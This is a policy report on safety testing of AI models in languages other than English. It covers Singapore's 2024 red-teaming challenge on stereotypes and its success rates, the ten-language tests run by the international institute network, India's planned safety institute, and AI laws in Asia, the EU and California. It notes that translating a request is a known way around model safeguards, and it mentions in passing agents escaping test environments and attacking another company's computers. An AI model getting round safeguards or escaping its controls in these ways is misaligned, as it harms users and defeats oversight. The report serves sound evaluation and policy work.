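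A deployer that changes a model's weights, however slightly, should therefore take over the developer's duty to test it. The law may draw the line elsewhere, but a threshold based on the amount of data or computing power would miss a case like this, where 1,000 harmless examples were enough. A company that only writes instructions, adds filters or supplies documents doesn't change the weights, so it is still just a deployer.

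The start-up wouldn't have to repeat every test the original developer ran. If it fine-tuned a model on Telugu, it could send the same harmful and harmless requests to the original and fine-tuned versions in Telugu, English and any other language its users often write in. A developer that hosts the fine-tuned model could run some of these tests itself and should share the results.

If the start-up then publishes its Telugu model for others to download, it becomes a full developer, and other deployers will rely on its tests.

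## What do national AI safety institutes test, and what can they not do?

National AI safety institutes test how models handle harmful requests, stereotypes, hacking and private data, and some test in languages that developers neglect. Most can't make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Institutes are therefore well suited to finding and publishing faults, but they can't be solely responsible for testing. Some governments don't yet have a working institute. India's government announced one in January 2025, but in October 2026 an official still described its formal creation as a future step.

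### The case for a public tester

A woman in Telangana who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot has no say in how a foreign developer spends its testing budget, but she can vote, and her state's health officials may hear the same complaint from other women. A government also has reasons to care about a language that earns a developer nothing. Small minorities have less influence, since 50,000 speakers of a language have few votes, and refugees may have none.

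A government can also bring together people a foreign company would struggle to find. Its hospital staff know how women describe the signs of pre-eclampsia, and its police know which frauds are common locally. If the government publishes its test results, every start-up in the country can use them, including those too small to run their own tests.

An institute usually has no model to sell, so it gains nothing from a flattering score. This is less true where the same government also promotes or builds AI. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the agency as an economic developer as well as a regulator. AI Singapore, the local partner for Singapore in that exercise, also made one of the four models that participants tested. In India, the programme setting up the safety institute also funds the development of Indian models. Institutes in this position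 should publish results for local and foreign models side by side.

Governments also care how a model's answers portray them. A tester who reports to a minister might mark an accurate answer about police violence as harmful. Outsiders could catch this if the institute published its questions and grading rules, except those on weapons.

### What an institute can't order

Without legal powers, an institute can do some kinds of testing freely and needs the developer's agreement for others:

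| Task | Possible without the developer's agreement? |
|---|---|
| Test an open-weight model | Yes, once the developer has released it |
| Test a hosted model through an ordinary account | Usually, unless the developer forbids such tests or closes the account |
| Test a model before release | No |
| Test a model with the surrounding filters off | Only if the weights are open |
| Find out which languages the safety training covered | No, beyond what the developer publishes |
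| Get a hosted model repaired | No |

Suppose an institute finds that a hosted model misses the indirect phrases that Telugu speakers use for suicidal feelings. It can tell the developer, warn deployers and publish the result, but if the developer does nothing, the model stays on sale. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, governments encouraged companies to join multilingual evaluations voluntarily, according to ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore.

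Some people in the industry want more than this. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured, a self-described testing specialist, calls for an independent regulator for high-risk and frontier AI that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay releases. He adds that tests in India should account for language, regional accents, caste and religion.

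Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for AI models voluntary but set binding rules for deployers in areas such as hiring, credit and public services. He argues that India mostly deploys models built elsewhere, so a blanket law would burden its start-ups. His approach would be easier to enforce because the deployers are in India, but it could hold a start-up responsible for a model's weakness in Telugu that only a foreign developer can fix.

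There is a reasonable case for keeping an institute separate from the regulator, because a developer may be more willing to share an unreleased model, or admit a weakness, if the testers can't fine it. The institute could pass serious findings to a health or consumer regulator, but if it passed on everything, developers would soon stop sharing. The institute and developers would need to agree in advance which findings stay confidential and for how long.

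### Singapore's 2024 challenge

A public body can bring together testers from several countries. IMDA ran Singapore's first red teaming challenge in November and December 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises tests of AI models. Fifty-four experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries, and another 308 people from seven countries took part online. They tested Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya 23 and AI Singapore's SEA-LION for stereotypes in English and regional languages.

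Before the event, IMDA asked the experts which prejudices mattered most in their countries. Each brought at least ten examples, in English and their own language, and the group from each country then voted on its priorities:

| Country | Local partner | Regional language | Top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Mandarin Chinese | National identity, geography, gender |
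| India | Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Hindi | Caste, religion, gender |
| Indonesia | National Research and Innovation Agency | Indonesian | Social and economic status, geography, religion |
| Japan | University of Tokyo | Japanese | Gender, social and economic status, ethnicity |
| Malaysia | Universiti Sains Malaysia | Malay | Ethnicity, religion, social and economic status |
| Singapore | AI Singapore | Malay | Ethnicity, religion, social and economic status |
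| South Korea | NAVER, an internet company | Korean | Gender, geography, physical appearance |
| Thailand | Electronic Transactions Development Agency | Thai | National identity, social and economic status, geography |
| Vietnam | Hanoi University of Science and Technology | Vietnamese | Geography, gender, age |

The discussions started from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a widely used American test of bias. It has no category for caste or for prejudice about people from a particular region, though five of the nine countries put regional prejudice in their top three. Even a shared category can mean different things in different countries. The Vietnamese experts worried about prejudice against the young, because people in Vietnam tend to treat age as a sign of wisdom, and a translated test about prejudice against old people would have missed this.

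Participants had to write as ordinary users, without tricks. In one sample prompt, the user has heard that a new colleague may soon be pregnant, doubts that the company should keep her, and asks how to raise this with the boss. If the model went along with a stereotype, the participant flagged the answer and a trained human annotator decided whether it was biased. Annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 flagged answers (about 60%) from the in-person event and 1,887 of 3,104 (about 61%) from online participants. So even with written guidelines, participants and annotators often disagreed about what counts as bias.

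Participants used a single prompt in 86.1% of their successful attempts to get a biased answer. This supports IMDA's view that bias turns up in everyday use, but the scoring also encouraged single prompts, since a success earned three points with one prompt and only one point with three. Positive-sounding questions worked particularly well. A model might refuse to name the Korean province with the ugliest people but name the one with the prettiest.

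Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successful attempts and English for 30.6%. These are shares of all successes, so they don't show how often the models failed in each language. Suppose participants made 400 attempts in regional languages and 176 in English, and half succeeded in each case. Regional languages would account for 200 of the 288 successes, or 69.4%, even though the models were equally biased in both.

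IMDA says the participants' language skills influenced the result, and treats the findings as indications. The graders also differed, because people affiliated with IMDA scored the English answers while each country appointed an annotator for its own language. The challenge therefore gives some evidence that safeguards against stereotypes are weaker outside English, but it can't show by how much. IMDA's 2026 challenge was more informative on this point because it calculated how often attempts succeeded in each language.

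The local list of concerns is probably the more useful result, because other testers can reuse it with any model. IMDA concluded that no single party can test all the world's languages and cultures, and that testers need a common method so they can rely on each other's results. It also found human testing and grading so labour-intensive that it began looking for ways to automate them.

### The international network

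The main attempt to share this work between governments is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It ran a pilot test in November 2024 and then the ten-language exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025) is the first account of that exercise.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and the members then reviewed the answers in the languages they knew. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese to check whether a different computing set-up would change the results. Without that check, two institutes could report different scores for the same model and wrongly attribute the difference to language.

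In the less well-known half of the exercise, on cybersecurity, the network gave Mistral Large two sets of hacking problems, one built by France, to see whether the model's abilities changed with the language. Japan and South Korea translated problems into their own languages, and the UK ran the tests. This time, members agreed at the start on how to prompt the model, which made the results quicker to review than in the pilot.

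Human reviewers found errors in the automated grading, especially in languages with less training data, which complicates IMDA's plan to automate more of the work. Automation would save the most effort in languages where qualified reviewers are scarce, but it seems to be least reliable in those languages. An institute could still use an automated judge to sort the answers, as long as native speakers recheck a sample in every language.

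The network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry updated in June 2026. The new name drops the word "safety", but it describes the joint tests fairly well, since members compare methods and measure models but don't certify anything. In its own account, the network warns readers not to treat the results as a sign that any model is safe or fit for release.

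Of the nine members that took part in the ten-language exercise, only Japan, Singapore and South Korea are Asian, and only Kenya is African. The United States also helped analyze the cybersecurity tests.

Japan had a larger role than South Korea or Kenya because it helped lead the exercise, repeated the Japanese tests and compared the model's hacking ability in Japanese and English. South Korea translated cybersecurity tests. Its institute later worked with Scale AI on ROK-FORTRESS, which is more useful to a Korean deployer than another translated test because it separates the effect of the Korean language from that of a Korean setting. Kenya's role is harder to judge from the published accounts, but Kiswahili was the only African language in the exercise.

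A country can take part without a full AI safety institute. Australia's Department of Industry describes the participants as a mix of AI safety institutes and other offices with a government mandate. Australia relied on researchers from its national science agency, a university and smaller specialist organisations. For a country with little money, this arrangement looks like a more realistic first step than building a large laboratory.

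### Languages without a government at the table

The exercise included Telugu, Farsi, Mandarin Chinese and Cantonese, although India, Iran and China, where these languages are mainly spoken, did not take part. Reviewers working for other governments must therefore have checked the answers. Many speakers of these languages live abroad, so a member can find fluent reviewers without those countries' help.

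This is much better than leaving the languages out, but it may miss local harms. A Telugu-speaking engineer in Sydney can see that an answer is garbled or explains how to commit fraud. She may not know how women in a particular district of Telangana describe bleeding, or whether the nearest clinic handles emergencies. An outside institute can therefore do much of the testing for dangerous requests that are the same everywhere, but testing for local harms needs people who live there.

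A neighbouring country can do some of the testing. Kenyan reviewers can read answers in Kiswahili for Tanzanians, but Tanzania has its own laws and health services. Malay was in the exercise because Singapore and others could test it. An Indonesian would understand much of it, but Indonesian has its own slang, and a tester in Jakarta would ask about different things.

Universities and other public bodies can also represent a language in safety testing before its country has an AI safety institute. Indonesia's partner in the 2024 challenge was a national research agency, Thailand's was a government agency for electronic transactions, and Malaysia and Vietnam took part through universities. Each of these bodies found people who could list local prejudices and test models for them, though none is a dedicated AI safety institute. The Philippines was not among the nine countries in the challenge,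 and none of these five countries took part in the network's ten-language exercise.

A university that participates this way can test a model once and publish a paper, but it may have no money to repeat the test when the developer releases the next version. It also has no vote on which languages or harms the network will test next. *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, from the Indian government agency NeGD, reports on a session at the New Delhi summit about how developing countries could act together to shape safety standards instead of simply accepting them. For languages, they could usefully start by demanding that the network let non-members propose test questions and nominate reviewers. This would require little of the members and would give Telugu speakers in India some influence over tests in Telugu.

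India could claim a larger role. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argued in late 2024 that an Indian institute could be a bridge between rich and developing countries. According to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*, people at a consultation on the plan called joining the network essential because they feared India would otherwise miss the chance to shape international standards. But India's government can't represent Yoruba or Khmer speakers just because India is also a developing country, so most of the language gap would remain even with India's membership.

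### Does India have an institute?

India has a safety research programme that it calls the IndiaAI Safety Institute, but by October 2026 it hadn't formally set up the institute as an organisation. This probably explains why official statements seem to contradict each other.

An Indian AI safety institute had been under discussion since at least September 2024, when Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, tentatively suggested what one might look like. The government then consulted on its scope and design, and the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" structure, in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and carry out projects. The institute was to base its research on Indian data and take account of the country's linguistic diversity. The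 announcement did not specify staff numbers or a separate budget.

A year later, in February 2026, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, still listed an AI Safety Institute among the new bodies the guidelines recommended setting up. Two days later, Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Safety Institute is dedicated mechanism for ethical, safe, and responsible deployment* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had presented the institute as part of India's answer to the misuse of AI. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as already at work.

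On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme behind the institute, said that 13 projects were in place and that he expected more after the institute's "formal constitution" (Business Standard, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026). The spokes therefore existed, at least as funded projects, before the hub had been set up.

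Most of the projects seem to build tools. A government answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of India's parliament, lists subjects such as reducing bias, auditing algorithms and "machine unlearning" (removing something a model has learned). The second round of funding included watermarks, deepfake detection and tools for stress-testing models. Some of this work could help someone test a model in Telugu, but none of the listed subjects is safety testing in Indian languages.

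The institute doesn't appear to have published one. At the same October event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. That may be too sweeping, since researchers have published safety tests in Indian languages, including IndicSafe, which covers 12 South Asian languages. His complaint is fairer if applied only to the government. IMDA reported in early 2025 that IndiaAI was considering its own red teaming exercise in languages beyond Hindi, which would be an obvious place for the institute to start.

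The delay is partly due to a small budget. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report to India's parliament by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget as ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is 10 million). The part for safe and trusted AI, which includes the institute, gets ₹20.46 crore, or a little over $2 million. That is about 0.2% of the total, a fifth of the amount set aside for overheads and contingencies, and just over a hundredth of the amount for the centre that develops Indian models.

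Even this budget would pay for a first round of tests, though. At the Samiksha pilot's rates of 10 rupees for a question and 20 for an evaluation, the institute could write 500 questions in each of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, and have two native speakers grade each answer from five models, for about 2.3 million rupees, or roughly 1% of the five-year budget. Doctors, engineers and coordination would make the total several times higher. The small budget therefore doesn't explain why no basic results have appeared in Telugu or Tamil, though it can explain why India has no large laboratory.

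Staff may be the harder problem. Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, praise India's guidelines but say the country still needs full-time experts to measure, monitor and inspect AI systems independently. A network of university projects can't easily replace them. A professor with a three-year grant can build a good test, but somebody has to run it within days of a new model's release and contact the developer if the results are bad.

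The Hindustan Times commentary *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* was published on 1 October 2026, 20 months after the minister's announcement. It warns that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world and India will inherit their decisions. This is already happening to some extent with languages, since other governments chose Telugu for the ten-language exercise, picked the questions and found the reviewers.

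The calls for an institute in the autumn of 2026 were mostly about the risks of AI agents rather than language. Ravindran and Joshi were responding to incidents in which agents escaped from their test environments, and Shrivastava cited an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company's computers. These are good reasons to have an institute, but one designed around them could spend its small budget on cybersecurity and never test whether a helpline in Telugu recognises an emergency. The mandate from January 2025 mentions linguistic diversity, so the government could require the institute to publish safety results for a set number of Indian languages each year.

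The government hasn't settled the wider rules either. In early October it promised to publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, but on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late.

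## What does the law require in India, Southeast Asia and elsewhere?

None of the main AI laws and guidelines in these places expressly requires anyone to test a model for safety in every language its users speak. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires the test data for a high-risk system to suit the place where people will use it, but that duty won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. India relies mostly on voluntary guidelines, while Vietnam has a binding law that sorts systems by risk. California requires developers to list the languages a model supports, but not to test the model in those languages.

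Under the EU AI Act, a start-up that builds a helpline on another company's model and sells it under its own name is the "provider" of an AI system. The "deployer" is the hospital or public agency that uses the helpline in its work. Vietnam's law also distinguishes between developers, providers and deployers. A duty on "deployers" in these laws may therefore fall on the start-up's customer.

### India's guidelines are voluntary

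India has no dedicated AI law. Its main AI policy document is a set of governance guidelines that a government committee completed in November 2025. The committee concluded that India didn't yet need a separate law because existing laws on crime, data and consumer protection could deal with many of the risks. It preferred that regulators in fields such as health and finance govern how AI is used, rather than the underlying technology. In practice, this puts more regulatory pressure on an Indian start-up that uses a foreign company's model than on the foreign company.

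The committee asks anyone developing or deploying AI in India to adopt voluntary standards and to publish reports on the risk of harm "in the Indian context". A developer that had tested only in English could hardly write such a report honestly, but the guidelines don't specify which languages to test. Their most specific recommendation on language is that organisations should accept complaints in multiple languages. A complaints line in Telugu would be useful, but people would use it only after the helpline had given somebody a bad answer.

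Regulators can enforce existing laws but not the voluntary measures. PIB acknowledges this weakness. It also acknowledges that India hasn't made clear how developers, deployers and users should share liability. The committee expects to turn some voluntary measures into binding rules as the industry matures, and says sensitive uses such as health may need extra safeguards.

Its proposal for graded liability could still encourage testing, because a company's responsibility would depend on what it did, how much risk it could anticipate and how much care it took. Suppose two start-ups launch similar Telugu helplines and each fails to recognise an emergency. A start-up that had tested its helpline with Telugu-speaking clinicians could show that it took care, giving it a stronger defence than one that had tested only in English. The proposal has no legal force by itself, so neither company can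 be sure that a court would follow it.

Existing law gives the woman using the helpline some protection. The committee notes that India's consumer authority can penalise misleading claims about AI services, which could include advertising a helpline as "safety tested in Telugu" after testing it only in English. But the Consumer Protection Act generally excludes free services, so a woman harmed by a free government helpline might not be able to claim under the Act. In health, the Indian Council of Medical Research's ethical guidelines call for bias audits and a clear division of responsibility between developers and healthcare providers.

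### When India asked for permission

India briefly tried a much stricter approach. On 1 March 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent online platforms an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). The ministry told them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India. They also had to label the models as possibly unreliable and report back within 15 days on what they had done.

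The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) traces the advisory to an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that Google's Gemini gave a journalist in the run-up to a national election, so the advisory wasn't a response to evidence about Indian languages.

Start-ups objected strongly. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) recounts their warnings that the rule could kill young companies and favour large ones that could afford to comply. The government's attempts to clarify the rule added to the confusion. MeitY hadn't defined "platform" or "under-tested", or said what would happen to a company that ignored the advisory. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that such advisories aren't binding rules under Indian law.

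On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, by the law firm JSA, compares the two versions. The ministry dropped the requirements for permission and a 15-day report, and allowed companies to release unreliable models if they warned users. It also applied the remaining duties to all platforms, after first indicating that they covered only large ones. It still did not define "under-tested".

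On an ordinary reading, a model tested only in English is under-tested in Telugu, so nearly every large model would have needed permission in most Indian languages. But the ministry hadn't set a test for developers to pass. Each decision would have depended on an official's judgment, and that official might have cared more about a model's answers on politics than its answers on pre-eclampsia.

The revised version has a different weakness, because a company can give a warning instead of running a test. A pop-up in English would not help a woman who reads only Telugu. Even one in Telugu would tell her only that the answer might be wrong, and she can't check whether it is. The 2025 committee later advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals unless they were necessary, so India seems unlikely to bring back a general permission rule.

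### India's planned law

During 2026 the Indian government moved towards legislation on AI. In April, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that a new government group on AI would argue for a single legal framework that included developers of large language models. In June, अंशु (2026) reported in the Hindi edition of Business Standard that a bill was possible before the end of the year. The IT ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, then said publicly that it was probably time to consider a separate AI law (*Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, The Pioneer, 2026).

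The most relevant detail appeared later in July, when another Hindi report, *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!* (ओझा, 2026), described a possible risk framework that companies would have to follow when launching new AI services in India. Depending on its wording, the framework could cover the foreign developer, the start-up or both.

Vaishnaw, the technology minister, left that question open when he promised a consultation paper in October. He told an audience in Delhi that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for risks such as user harm, according to *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (The New Indian Express, 2026). "The industry" includes both a developer with billions of dollars in sales and a five-person company in Hyderabad. The paper is now late, and the ministry blames developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times.

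India imposes binding rules on AI when it sees an urgent problem. Since February 2026, platforms have had to remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. That rule deals with deepfakes after they appear. A helpline's bad advice in a private conversation would probably not reach a court in time.

In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argues that an Indian law should borrow the EU's risk-based design and hold the state to the same standard as business. Including the state matters for languages because governments will provide many of the services that poor and rural people use in Telugu or Odia. A law that exempted the state would not cover the customer in the helpline example.

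### Vietnam's binding law

Vietnam was the first country in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). The National Assembly adopted the law in December 2025 and it took effect on 1 March 2026, according to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

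Vietnam's AI law has three levels of risk. Providers must assess their own systems and assign them to the right level before deployment (VietnamPlus, *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*). High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, a formal check that they meet the legal requirements. In July 2026 the government published a list of 46 high-risk systems as part of a decree (Viet Nam News, *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems*, 2026). The list should make it harder for a provider to put a dangerous product in a lower category.

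These duties depend on risk, and the main provisions don't specify which languages a provider must test. Most products for the Vietnamese market will work in Vietnamese, so a competent assessor would probably test them in that language. Speakers of minority languages such as Hmong or Khmer are less well protected, because a provider could pass an assessment in Vietnamese with a product that gives dangerous answers in Hmong.

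Vietnam's law is unusually clear about who pays for harm. Article 29, as translated in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 3)*, requires the deployer of a high-risk system to compensate the injured person even if the deployer followed the rules. On certain conditions, the deployer can then ask the provider or developer for reimbursement. If a Vietnamese hospital ran a high-risk helpline, an injured patient could claim compensation from the hospital without working out whether the foreign model or the start-up's filter was at fault.

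The rule gives the hospital a strong reason to ask for test results before it buys. It could also leave the hospital paying for a fault that only a foreign developer could have found or fixed, so the hospital should settle reimbursement in the contract. A large hospital may manage that, but a small clinic has little chance of negotiating with a company in California.

It is too early to know how well Vietnam's AI law works. The National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025) gives systems already in operation 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field, so some have until September 2027.

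### Singapore and its neighbours

Singapore gives more practical advice on testing than Vietnam but doesn't require companies to follow it. India's committee describes Singapore's approach as voluntary and based on particular uses. Singapore offers a governance framework for generative AI, testing software called AI Verify, and a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The kit is mainly for companies that build products and covers risks such as made-up facts, harmful content and leaked data.

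Singapore's advice on language is also the most specific, since IMDA recommends running test attacks on an application in every language it supports. Companies are not legally required to follow this advice, but banks and hospitals must still satisfy their own regulators.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and expanded it to cover generative AI in January 2025. ASEAN can't fine a company under either document. At a regional legal forum in August 2026, a Vietnamese deputy prime minister called on ASEAN members to develop principles for using AI, according to Viet Nam News' *Deputy PM calls on ASEAN to develop AI use principles* (2026). Such principles could help if they led countries to accept each other's tests. Malaysia, Singapore and Brunei could then share much of the testing in Malay.

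When Vietnam's law took effect in March 2026, four of its larger neighbours were still working on theirs:

- Malaysia had voluntary national guidelines and was drafting an AI governance bill, which the government hoped to bring to parliament in mid-2026.
- Thailand had consulted on draft principles for an AI law in 2025.
- Indonesia was preparing presidential regulations on AI ethics and a national roadmap, which would not need a vote in parliament.
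- The Philippines had several competing AI bills in Congress.

Drafts are easier to change than laws, so these countries could still add a duty to test in local languages. They would have to choose the languages carefully. In Indonesia, a rule that covered all of the country's more than 700 languages would be impractical, but one that covered only Indonesian would miss people who mainly speak Javanese or Sundanese at home.

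### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that develop AI and to those that use it in products. Companies offering "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending, must manage its risks, arrange human supervision and keep records of their safety measures. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life.

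A company can't do this properly without testing, but the Act doesn't specify which languages to test. For a product sold in South Korea, a regulator could reasonably expect tests in Korean and, given the ROK-FORTRESS results, tests that use scenarios set in Korea.

South Korea's science ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. India's committee calls this "moderate enforcement", which seems to overstate its strength. If a proper safety test in one language cost $100,000, a company that cared only about money would rather pay the fine. Most large companies would still obey a government order, partly to protect their reputation and their business in the country.

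### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for finished systems. A developer of a general-purpose model must document how it tested the model and tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do (some open-weight developers are exempt). Developers of the most powerful models must also run adversarial tests and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

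The Act doesn't list languages for these adversarial tests. But the European Commission could reasonably find testing inadequate if a developer tests weapons requests only in English, because translating a request into another language is one of the best-known ways around a model's safeguards. Attackers in Europe can use any language, so EU law may give developers a reason to test dangerous requests in Telugu too.

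The provider of a high-risk system must test it before selling it. Article 10 requires the test data to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. This also applies to a company that builds on somebody else's model and does no training itself.

Suppose a start-up sells a maternity helpline to a health authority in Latvia. The Act treats systems that sort emergency patients by urgency as high-risk, so it might cover a helpline that decides who needs immediate care. Tests in English alone would hardly reflect a Latvian setting. The start-up should probably test in Russian too, because many people in Latvia speak it at home and the rule depends on the setting, not on a list of official languages.

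The duty has important gaps. It doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot, even if many people ask it for medical advice. It also depends on the provider's declared purpose, so a start-up could try to avoid testing in Russian by declaring that its helpline is only for Latvian speakers. And the Act doesn't set a pass mark or the number of test questions for each language.

The health authority, as the "deployer", has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and make sure a person can oversee it. A public body must also assess who could be harmed where it uses the system. This assessment should show that Russian speakers will use the helpline. The health authority doesn't have to run the safety tests itself.

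The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the National Law Review reported. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later.

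*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) tested five advanced models for jailbreaks in the EU's 24 official languages. It proposed mandatory assessments of how well models work in each language and how easily attackers can get around their safeguards. The models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the proposal still makes sense. The Commission could adopt much of it without a new law, through guidance on what counts as adequate adversarial testing.

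### California's list of languages

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes the languages it supports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

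The two requirements aren't connected. A developer could list 40 languages and assess catastrophic risks only in English, and readers might assume it had tested in all 40. A second list, of the languages tested for safety, would prevent that misunderstanding.

The law also leaves out most local harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Bad advice to pregnant women in Telangana could harm more than 50 of them over a year without being a single incident. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

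### The language of documents and the language of tests

Some laws have clear rules about the language of documents, which are easy to mistake for rules about the language of testing. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to translate their declarations of conformity into a language that the national authorities can easily understand. The Latvian regulator could therefore receive a declaration in Latvian for a system that nobody had properly tested in Latvian.

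Documents in the local language help inspectors and staff, because a nurse who can't read the instructions may not know when to overrule the helpline. But only a test shows whether the helpline recognises the way a Latvian woman describes a severe headache. India's recommendation on multilingual complaints and California's list of supported languages are also useful, but neither requires anyone to check an answer.

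Governments may prefer rules about documents because an official can quickly see whether a manual is in Latvian. To check a safety test, the official needs to know who wrote the questions, who graded the answers and which version of the model was tested. A law that requires tests in a language should therefore also require the company to keep this information. Otherwise, a company could comply with 20 machine-translated questions.

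### How far can a regulator reach a foreign developer?

A country can usually pass a law that applies to foreign companies serving its people, but enforcing it is harder. The EU AI Act covers companies that put a model or system on the EU market, wherever they are based. Many foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU, whom officials can contact and hold to account. South Korea requires the same of larger foreign companies. Vietnam's AI law covers foreign entities operating in the country, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Assembly adopted Law on Artificial Intelligence*.

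The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with sales of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, enough to pay for safety tests in many languages. The European Commission can also demand documents, examine the model and, in serious cases, restrict it or take it off the market. A regulator in a smaller country may have none of these powers, and without access to the developer's records it can't easily tell whether a test took place.

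India has more influence than most countries because it is a large market, and some developers have opened offices there. Its Information Technology Act also covers some offences committed abroad that involve computers in India. The government can order internet companies to block a service, but only on grounds such as national security and public order. It would have to stretch those grounds to cover a model that nobody had tested in Telugu, and blocking the model would shut down every Indian product that depends on it.

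Open-weight models are even harder to control, because fining the developer doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. An Indian regulator would have to act against the local companies that use those copies, even when the weakness was in the original model.

People in countries with weak regulators may benefit from rules elsewhere. If the EU makes a developer fix its model's refusals in French or Portuguese, people in Senegal and Mozambique get the improved model too. It won't necessarily protect them against local dangers, and speakers of Wolof or Makhuwa may benefit very little. No large foreign regulator has an obvious reason to ask for medical safety tests in Telugu, so India would have to ask for them itself.

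The table compares the rules. "No" in the third column means that the main duties don't mention language or local setting.

| Place | Who must test? | Does the duty mention language or local setting? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Nobody under the AI guidelines, which are voluntary | Risk reports should cover the Indian context; complaints in multiple languages | Regulators for each field, but only under existing laws |
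| Vietnam | Providers must classify all systems; high-risk ones need a conformity assessment | No | Government authorities |
| Singapore | Nobody under the general AI frameworks | Yes, in IMDA's testing advice | Nobody for the frameworks; regulators for each field under their own rules |
| ASEAN | Nobody; the guides are voluntary | No binding duty | Nobody |
| Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Philippines (early 2026) | Nobody under a general AI law; drafts in progress | Not settled | Not settled |
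| South Korea | Developers of very large models and companies offering high-impact AI, as part of managing risk | No | Science ministry; fines up to 30 million won |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Developer | No, but adversarial testing may need to cover several languages | European Commission |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Company that sells the system under its name | Yes, test data must suit the local setting; language not named | Mainly national authorities |
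| California | Large frontier developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Developers must list supported languages, but not test them | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |

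## Can public buyers require tests in local languages?

A public buyer can require safety tests in a local language by writing them into the contract, without waiting for a new law. Few seem to do so. Indian tenders mostly call for products that work in several languages, while American and European purchasing rules barely mention language. A 2025 tender for a farm-advice service in Maharashtra comes closest. It requires a safeguard that works in Indian languages but doesn't set a test for it.

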